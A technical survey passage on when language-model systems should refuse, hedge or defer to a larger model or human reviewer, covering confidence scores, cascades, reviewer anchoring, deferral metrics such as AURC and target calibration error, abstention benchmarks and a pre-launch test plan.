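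Trained refusal is also hard to adjust. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence needed to justify answering from 25% to 75%, but in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. On PopQA, for example, Qwen3-8B answered between 19.0% and 20.3%. A developer can change a threshold set outside the model without retraining, but should refit the score after any further training. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B.

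Moon tried to train a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. After training on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the looser threshold of 0.3. After training with two more thresholds, it answered more questions at looser thresholds, as intended. Neither version was robust to changes in wording. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, the version trained on two thresholds answered 93% or more of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 1%.

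These results favour an outside rule wherever the developer can get a good confidence score. The model's own refusals can still serve as a second check, but an outside threshold can only add more refusals, because it can't recover an answer the model never gave.

### Turning a flagged token into a hedge

A hedge has to apply to the claim in doubt. Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1912 and carried trams", with a probability of 0.55 for "1912" and 0.40 for "1915". The software first finds the claim that contains the flagged token, here the opening date. It then checks whether the alternative would change the meaning. The two years contradict each other, so the date needs a hedge. No hedge would be needed if the two candidates were "opened" and "was opened".

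The software then looks up how often similar claims with similar scores were right in labelled data. If the figure is about 60%, the software can rewrite the sentence as "The bridge probably opened in 1912, though it may have been 1915, and it carried trams." The claim about trams stays unqualified. If the system shows text as the model writes it, this check has to finish before the sentence appears.

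A fixed table that maps scores to phrases ties the wording to measured accuracy, for example by using "probably" for claims that are right 60% to 80% of the time. The link is weaker when the model chooses the phrase. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to rate their earlier answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with confidence based on token probabilities, and they were worse than that confidence measure at separating right answers from wrong ones.

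The ratings helped to predict which questions the models would refuse, even after allowing for token probabilities. The models gave these ratings on request, so the result doesn't show how closely an unprompted "I think" or "possibly" follows the probabilities.

Frequent hedging makes each hedge less useful. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims, slightly more of the removed claims were true than false. If a system hedged those claims instead, readers who disregarded the hedged claims would lose true facts, readers who ignored the hedges would accept false claims, and readers who checked every hedged claim would have to look up about two to find each error. A lower cut-off score would hedge fewer true claims but leave more false ones unmarked.

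Hedging is therefore suitable when the user can easily check the answer. A traveller can look up an uncertain opening time, but a patient can't check an uncertain dose in the same way, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous if the model says "probably".

### Confidence tokens and cascades

A small model can be trained to signal when a question should go to a larger one. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, add two tokens to the small model's vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident". The model answers a set of training questions, and the developer attaches the confident token to each right answer and the unconfident token to each wrong one. The developer then trains the model on these labelled answers, but uses only the token from the wrong ones so that the model doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

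In use, the model writes its answer, and the software reads the probabilities of the two tokens at the next position:

confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If the score is below the threshold, a larger model answers the question instead. Chuang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as the small models and Llama 3 70B as the large one, on general knowledge, science, mathematics and medical questions. When the small models passed on the same share of questions, confidence tokens gave higher accuracy than ordinary token probabilities or stated confidence. They were also best at detecting multiple-choice questions from which the researchers had removed the right option, although the training included no such questions.

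The score is not automatically calibrated, because the method lets the developer leave out some of the wrong answers during training. If 60% of a group of answers are right and the developer drops half of the wrong ones, 75% of the remaining training examples are right, and the model learns a score that is too high. Training also depends only on whether the small model was right, so the score can't identify questions that the larger model would get wrong too.

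A cascade can add a person as the last step. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, then one with 8 billion, then a simulated expert. They scored the small model's answer with a yes-or-no version of P(True), calibrated on 100 labelled cases.

The check worked better when the larger model did it, which still takes much less computation than having that model write a full answer. With the larger model checking, the cascade's accuracy gain per extra unit of computation on easy science questions was 118% higher than when the larger model answered everything. The gain was 38% higher on harder science questions, and there was no clear benefit on two sets of medical questions. When the small model checked its own answers, there was no clear benefit on any of the four sets.

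The rule for involving the expert is flawed because it depends on how precisely the system can estimate an answer's chance of being right, not on the chance itself. If the system precisely estimates that the larger model's answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, the answer still goes to the user. A developer should escalate when the chance of error is high enough to justify the cost of a review.

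The cascade had a lower combined cost of errors, computing and reviews than either model alone on three of the four sets. This result assumes that the expert is always right and that a review costs a tenth as much as an error. The system adjusted its thresholds using only the cases it escalated, so its confident errors would go undetected. Sending a random sample of confident answers for review would reveal some of these errors.

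### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can receive a deferred case alone or with the model's prediction and reasons. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call deferral with the prediction and reasons guided deferral. They tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to read reports of spinal scans and judge whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at six levels of the lower spine. For each judgement, the model gave a probability, a reason the disorder might be present and a reason it might not. They decided which cases to defer using a classifier that reads the model's hidden states. The classifier ranked the cases better than the stated probability did.

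In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spinal specialists, judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Each participant answered before seeing anything from the model. If the answer matched the model's, the participant moved on to the next case. If it didn't, the participant saw the model's guidance and could keep or change the answer.

All 20 participants were more accurate with the guidance, and on average they also did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply deferring to it. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and specialists may gain less from the guidance.

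The design limits over-reliance because participants committed to an answer first. Every case was a yes-or-no question, so when the participant and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right and a second look could help. But the design does not catch mistakes they both made, because cases where they agreed got no second look.

Showing the prediction first would save the reviewer time but could create anchoring, where people stay too close to the first judgement they see. Strong and colleagues list this as a risk that clinicians should learn about, but do not measure it. Anchoring would be especially harmful in escalated cases, where the model's suggestions are least reliable. Suppose reviewers working alone get 80% of these cases right, and the model gets 60% right. If reviewers accept the model's answer without checking in half the cases, their accuracy falls to 70%, which halves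 the improvement from review.

A developer can measure both the benefit of the guidance and over-reliance on it by recording the reviewer's answer before and after the guidance appears. The developer then counts how often reviewers corrected a wrong answer and how often they over-relied on the guidance by abandoning a right one. If recording two answers takes too long for every case, a random sample is enough.

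### Matching the action to the kind of doubt

A low probability alone is not enough to determine whether a system should refuse, hedge or hand over to a person. Suppose a system receives three questions, and for each one the model gives its top three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

- In which town was a little-known councillor born? The candidates are Leeds, Bradford and Hull.
- In which year did London host the Summer Olympics? The candidates are 2012, 1948 and 1908.
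- What is an upholstered seat for several people called? The candidates are "sofa", "couch" and "settee".

The margin is 0.05 and the entropy is 1.01 in all three cases, so any rule based only on the probabilities has to treat them alike, even though each needs a different response. The model lacks the information to give the councillor's birthplace, so the system should refuse or escalate. All three Olympic years are correct, so the system should list them or ask which Games the user means. The three words for the seat mean the same thing, so the system should answer with any one of them.

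Comparing the candidates' meanings identifies the seat question. To separate the other two, the system can write out the possible readings of the question and answer each one several times. The total uncertainty over answers A then splits into two parts:

H(A) = H(A | R) + I(A; R)

where R is the reading of the question. The first part, H(A | R), is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed, and it reflects missing knowledge. The second, I(A; R), is the part that comes from not knowing which reading the user intended. If the readings of the Olympics question are the first, second and most recent London Games, and the model answers each with certainty, all 1.01 comes from the ambiguity. The question about the councillor has one reading, so all 1.01 reflects missing knowledge. The split is only as good as the list of readings, and a model that overlooks one will mistake ambiguity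 for ignorance.

| Kind of doubt | How to recognise it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge that someone else has | Candidates contradict each other under a single reading | Escalate, or hedge if errors are cheap and easy to check |
| Missing knowledge that nobody has | The question concerns an unknown future event or relies on a false premise | Refuse and explain why |
| Ambiguous question | Answers agree within each reading but differ between readings | Ask which reading the user means, or answer each one |
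| Several good wordings | Candidates have the same meaning | Answer normally |
| Several valid answers | Each candidate meets the conditions in the request | Answer normally |
| Widespread misconception | The model may be confident, so the probabilities give no warning | Check the answer against a trusted source |

Comparing meanings takes the least computation of these checks, so a system should do it first and write out alternative readings only when the candidates disagree.

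## Testing whether deferral delivers the promised error rate

A developer who deploys a deferral trigger usually promises something about the answers it lets through, such as that no more than 2% will be wrong. AUROC does not test that promise, because it gives the same weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer. The most confident errors matter most, since even a strict threshold lets them through.

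Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a developer can rank them by either of two scores. Score X ranks 20 wrong answers above all the right ones and the other 180 below them. Score Y ranks 720 right answers at the top, then all 200 wrong ones, then the last 80 right ones. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.9.

| Answers accepted | Error rate with score X | Error rate with score Y |
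|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 0% |
| 720 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 820 | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% |

With score X, the error rate never falls below 2.4%, and making the threshold stricter beyond that point raises it. A developer who needs an error rate under 1% can therefore use only score Y. If 2.5% is acceptable, score X is the better choice because it lets the system answer 820 questions, compared with 738 for score Y.

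### Measuring the trade-off and the broken promise

A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. The evaluator sorts the test answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the accepted answers against the share accepted. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average error rate over all levels of coverage.

Even an ideal ordering, with every right answer above every wrong one, has some area under its curve, because the errors come in as coverage approaches 100%. If the overall error rate is e, the ideal area is:

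e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

The excess area (E-AURC) is the area under the actual curve minus this ideal. In the example, it is 0.094 for score X and 0.019 for score Y, a fivefold difference that AUROC does not reflect.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives a real curve with a small excess area, 0.010. The model got 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong, and the top 35% contained no errors. Deferring the other 20% therefore caught 64 of the 89 errors but also deferred 179 right answers. When the model passed its doubtful cases to a larger one, a learned deferral rule did no better than deferring based on the model's top probability.

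Neither area shows whether a threshold keeps its promise on new cases. Target calibration error (TCE) does. The evaluator chooses a range of target error rates α, fits a threshold to each on labelled calibration data, and measures the error rate R(α) among the answers accepted in a separate test set:

TCE = average over α of |R(α) − α|

If a threshold fitted for a 5% error rate produces 8%, and one fitted for 10% produces 9%, the gaps are 3 and 1 percentage points, and the TCE over the two targets is their average, 2 points. Gaps count equally in either direction, so a threshold that is too cautious raises the TCE as much as one that lets too many errors through. Developers should therefore look at the separate gaps as well as the average.

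AUROC is also hard to compare between question formats. On a multiple-choice test, a lucky guess gets the same confidence as an unlucky one, which limits how well any score can separate right answers from wrong ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) derives this limit. If a is the accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing is K = (a − c) / (1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is ½(1 + K/a). Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right, so its ceiling was 0.735. Its AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor against that ceiling than against a maximum of 1.

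### Four small models at strict targets

Phillips and colleagues used these measures to test Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They drew 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). Each model answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1, and a language model marked that answer right or wrong. Each model also gave ten more answers per question at a temperature of 1 for calculating semantic entropy.

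The study compared semantic entropy with two other signals. One was sequence likelihood, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of their token probabilities. The other was a probe that predicts correctness from the model's hidden state just before the answer begins. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, and its last column shows the result of combining semantic entropy with the probe in a logistic regression.

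| Model | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

No score was best for every model, and sequence likelihood was no better than chance for Gemma. The probe worked better than semantic entropy for Qwen because Qwen repeats some wrong answers every time, which gives them the same semantic entropy of zero as the right answers it always repeats. Zero is the lowest possible entropy, so any threshold that lets the system answer at all accepts all of these answers, including the errors. The probe's scores for these answers varied, and often indicated more risk for the wrong ones.

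The next table averages the results over the four models. Phillips and colleagues calculated TCE for targets between 5% and 30%.

| Score | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA TCE | BioASQ AUROC | BioASQ TCE | MedicalQA AUROC | MedicalQA TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.646 | 0.189 | 0.662 | 0.278 | 0.622 | 0.553 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.084 | 0.760 | 0.109 | 0.702 | 0.411 |
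| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.061 | 0.721 | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.491 |

With sequence likelihood, the actual error rate on TriviaQA differed from its target by 19 percentage points on average. The probe came closer to its targets there than semantic entropy did, despite its lower AUROC. The gaps on MedicalQA are very large partly because the models got only 17% to 23% of those questions right and, when no threshold allowed any answers, the study substituted the model's overall error rate for the missing one. A high TCE can therefore mean that the system would have refused every question.

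Entropy-based scores could not meet strict targets for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where the model got half the questions wrong. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved both measures of deferral, reducing the excess area from 0.132 to 0.114 and the TCE from 0.071 to 0.061. These differences are within sampling error, but a developer who looked only at AUROC would have chosen semantic entropy alone, which did worse on both deferral measures.

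Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. Their full results support this for sequence likelihood, where the probe raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set and reduced the TCE in eight. The case is weaker for semantic entropy, where AUROC and TCE each improved in only five of the 12, and the excess area in seven. This may be because they fitted the combination to the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the combination may have given it too much weight.

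The test sets had only 150 questions each. If a system answers half of them, a 5% error rate is about four errors, and one more raises the rate by over a percentage point. The researchers also set their thresholds without the safety margin that a confidence bound would add. The study covers only short answers from small models, and larger models may fail in different ways.

*HARISSA* (2026), a system for running language models on local hardware, gives further support for probes. When 10% of queries in a set of hard reasoning tasks were deferred, wrong answers remained on 4.9% of queries with a probe and 7.6% with sequence likelihood. The probe did best in five of six combinations of task and hardware setting. On medical exam questions, deferring 8.7% of queries removed 32% of the wrong answers, nearly four times as many as deferring the same share at random.

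### Asking the question again

Semantic entropy fails on errors that a model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that these errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger, and that four types of error detector all perform poorly on them. Althoubi reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that did not.

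Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi tested Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice problems. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten combinations of model and problem set, typically by 13 percentage points. The models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement between answers still predicted correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for the 32B model on unfamiliar problem sets, compared with 0.89 without reasoning.

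The simplest version of the trigger checks whether repeated answers agree, without using probabilities or comparing meanings. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) put each of 130 questions five times to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and took each model's most common answer. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and 9.5% of those were wrong. In the other 99 cases, the most common answer was wrong 62% of the time.

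Deferring whenever the answers differ would catch 61 of the 101 errors but also defer 38 correct answers. The developer can't make this trigger stricter, because five matching answers already get the best possible score. The lowest error rate it can reach on these questions is therefore 9.5%, unless the developer adds more samples or another signal. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was much higher for instructions about format (0.96) than for multiple-choice questions (0.66), so the pooled results overstate how well the method works on factual questions.

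A second request can also change the question slightly. In the method from *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with "I don't know" as an extra option. The system abstains if the answer changes in any way. *Second Guess* tests this on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, in 16 combinations of model and question set.

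| | Errors caught, per 100 questions | Right answers deferred, per 100 questions | Deferred answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | 20.1 | 9.3 | 68% |
| Token entropy above a fixed threshold | 8.3 | 4.6 | 64% |

The changed-answer rule caught more than twice as many errors, but it also deferred more than twice as many questions. A looser entropy threshold would have caught more errors too, so these results don't show which method catches more when both defer the same number of questions. The changed-answer rule had a clearer advantage after fine-tuning on the questions' format, which made the models more confident and their entropy less informative about errors. The extra option, "I don't know", worked mostly by causing the model to switch to a different answer. On one set of questions, Qwen3 4B moved 21 of its wrong answers to a different option and only two to "I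 don't know".

### Long reasoning as a warning

Reasoning models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses this tendency to trigger deferral, sending a question to a human expert when the model's output exceeds a set number of tokens. This method needs only a token count, so it can work with APIs that hide both the reasoning and the probabilities.

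The test used 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Deferring 7.5% of the questions reduced the error rate of Qwen3 235B from 2.8% to below 1%. For DeepSeek R1, the error rate fell from 5.8% to about 4% at the same deferral rate, and to about 3% with 20% deferred. OpenAI's o3, which got 3.8% wrong, did not improve. The result for Qwen3 is based on few errors, since 2.8% of 500 questions is only 14.

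To save time, Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model without reasoning in front of the reasoning model. The faster model could answer a question, pass it to the reasoning model or send it directly to the expert. When the faster model handled 60% of the questions, the system with DeepSeek R1 responded 37% faster, but average accuracy across deferral rates fell from 96% to 91%. The time saving was smaller than expected because the questions left for the reasoning model were the ones it took longest to answer.

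The length of a model's reasoning is a useful signal of error on average, but a weak one for a single answer. *U-Space* reports that the median length was 1.3 to 4.8 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones on four question sets, but the lengths overlapped substantially. In Althoubi's tests, length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple choice. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on unfamiliar problem sets for all eight models tested, and for six of them length lost more than any other signal.

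A length threshold can therefore fail when the questions change. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted triggers to 12 reasoning models' work on solvable school mathematics problems, then tested them on four existing benchmarks that mix solvable and unsolvable problems. An unsolvable problem might, for example, lack a necessary fact. A good trigger stops the reasoning on unsolvable problems but not on solvable ones. The table compares triggers based on the length of the reasoning, the entropy of the model's answer partway through it, and the frequency of 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine". Each cell gives the share of solvable problems stopped by mistake, then the share of unsolvable problems stopped.

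| Test problems | Length | Answer entropy | Phrases of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC, similar to the fitting data | 4.5% / 32% | 4.8% / 45% | 5.4% / 71% |
| UMWP, with shorter reasoning | 0.6% / 9% | 1.3% / 15% | 5.5% / 49% |
| MiP, with longer reasoning | 20.7% / 62% | 19.4% / 55% | 3.2% / 73% |
| MMLU mathematics, with longer reasoning | 12.9% / 40% | 2.6% / 15% | 2.6% / 75% |

The same length threshold stopped fewer than 1% of solvable problems in one set and more than 20% in another. The entropy threshold, which depends on the model's probabilities, was also unstable. Counting phrases was the most stable method, but it requires access to the written reasoning and detects only the doubts that the model writes down.

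### Questions without a right answer

A test set must include unanswerable questions to show whether a system declines them. AbstentionBench, a widely used benchmark, covers six kinds, listed in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026): questions that omit a necessary fact, have no known answer, contain a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement, allow several readings, or have an answer that has changed since training. That study ran 8,220 prompts from the benchmark, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Because the rest were answerable, a model that always abstains does badly. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench showed that training a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining.

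*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared confidence in right answers, wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. Confidence was highest for right answers but barely separated the other two groups. A system can therefore use a confidence threshold to withhold both, but not to decide whether to pass the question to an expert, who might know the answer, or explain that there isn't one.

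*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tested recent frontier models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question appeared once with the right option and once with a fourth wrong option in its place, and both versions let the model abstain. Every model answered each version three times at high reasoning effort. The last column, calculated from the reported results, gives the approximate share of answers that were right when the right option was available, excluding abstentions.

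| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
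| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. When the right option is present, Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake, which is too harsh on a model that abstains because it doesn't know the answer. When the right option was present, Astra answered only 37% of the questions but got about 92% of its answers right. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half, and its answers were no more accurate than those of the Gemini models, which answered almost every question.

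Even Astra chose a wrong option 26% of the time when no right one was available. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. The test also measures the models' own decisions to abstain and does not evaluate a trigger based on token probabilities, which OpenAI's API does not supply for Astra.

### Evidence from live systems

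Little public evidence shows how deferral performs in live use. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, reports no known earlier study that measured the difference between how often people accept a system's output in demonstrations and in production, or how much review work that difference creates.

Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024) compared three ways of scoring data extracted from financial documents: logprobs, separate calibrator models and a majority vote. The majority vote worked best. This is a useful comparison on a company's own task, but it doesn't show how many errors a deployed threshold let through.

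Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that engineers later reversed none of 671 low-risk software changes that skipped human review, compared with two of 513 similar changes that people had reviewed. The true reversal rate for the unreviewed changes could still be as high as 0.6%. The result supports selective review in general, but it doesn't measure how well token probabilities find errors. Reversals may also undercount errors, because engineers may not have noticed every fault.

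Other work describes production uses but tests them on benchmark questions. *Pinocchio* (2026) gives an example for financial analysts in which 571 outputs were marked reliable and 27 of them (4.7%) were wrong. Doubtful outputs go to a junior analyst, who the researchers assumed would be 75% accurate.

### A test with 1,000 cases

Before launch, a developer can count the consequences of each threshold. In this invented test, a system answers 1,000 labelled cases and gets 120 wrong. The last column assumes that reviewers get 10% of the deferred cases wrong.

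| Defer below | Coverage | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless deferrals | Error rate among answers | Final errors, with reviewers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 100% | 0 | 120 | 0 | 12.0% | 120 |
| 0.70 | 92% | 40 | 80 | 40 | 8.7% | 88 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 75 | 45 | 125 | 5.6% | 65 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 97 | 23 | 253 | 3.5% | 58 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 112 | 8 | 488 | 2.0% | 68 |

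The error rate among the system's own answers keeps falling as the threshold rises, but the total number of errors, including reviewers' errors, is lowest at 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.99 sends reviewers another 250 cases. The model got 15 of these wrong, while the reviewers would get 25 wrong. Needless deferrals also grow quickly. Half of the answers deferred at 0.70 were wrong, compared with only 6% of those added by the last step.

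The developer should compare the trigger with deferring the same number of cases at random. Random deferral of 350 cases would catch about 42 errors, while the 0.95 threshold catches 97. The developer should also compare it with deferring the cases with the longest answers or reasoning. Althoubi found that the number of words of doubt, such as "maybe", predicted Qwen3 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.81. After he removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, so the words added nothing beyond length.

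### A test plan

The test cases should come from live traffic, or from a pilot if the system hasn't launched. The developer can fit the threshold on data from earlier weeks and test it on data from later ones, which shows how well it works after ordinary changes in what users ask. The sample should keep the unanswerable, ambiguous and badly worded questions that benchmark authors tend to remove. The test should also use the deployed prompt, decoding settings and output format.

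To find confident errors after launch, the developer can have reviewers check a random monthly sample of the answers that went straight to users, without showing the reviewers the model's confidence. With the example's 0.95 threshold, a sample of 200 should contain about seven errors. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off about one month in 20 if the error rate hadn't changed, and about three months in four if it had doubled.

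The deferred cases need their own check. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, argues that a deferral rate alone can't show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. A second reviewer can independently judge a sample of them to estimate how often the first reviewer was wrong. Because deferred cases tend to be harder than average, Zellinger and Thomson suggest choosing experts by their results on difficult questions only.

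Results by subgroup often need more data than the overall result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test cases are in Spanish and the system answers 65 of them, with three errors. The measured error rate is 4.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.5%. The developer can collect extra cases for the languages, topics and user groups where errors would do the most harm, and have the system defer more often in those groups until there is enough evidence.

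A new model needs a new threshold, even if the old score still ranks answers well. Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score on one model family and applied it to others. The AUROC stayed above 0.80 in five of six transfers, but a score fitted on Gemma 3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3 itself. The developer should run the new model on the stored test cases, refit the threshold and recount the missed errors before any user sees the model's answers. If the provider can update a model without renaming it, running a fixed set of test prompts every day can reveal the change.
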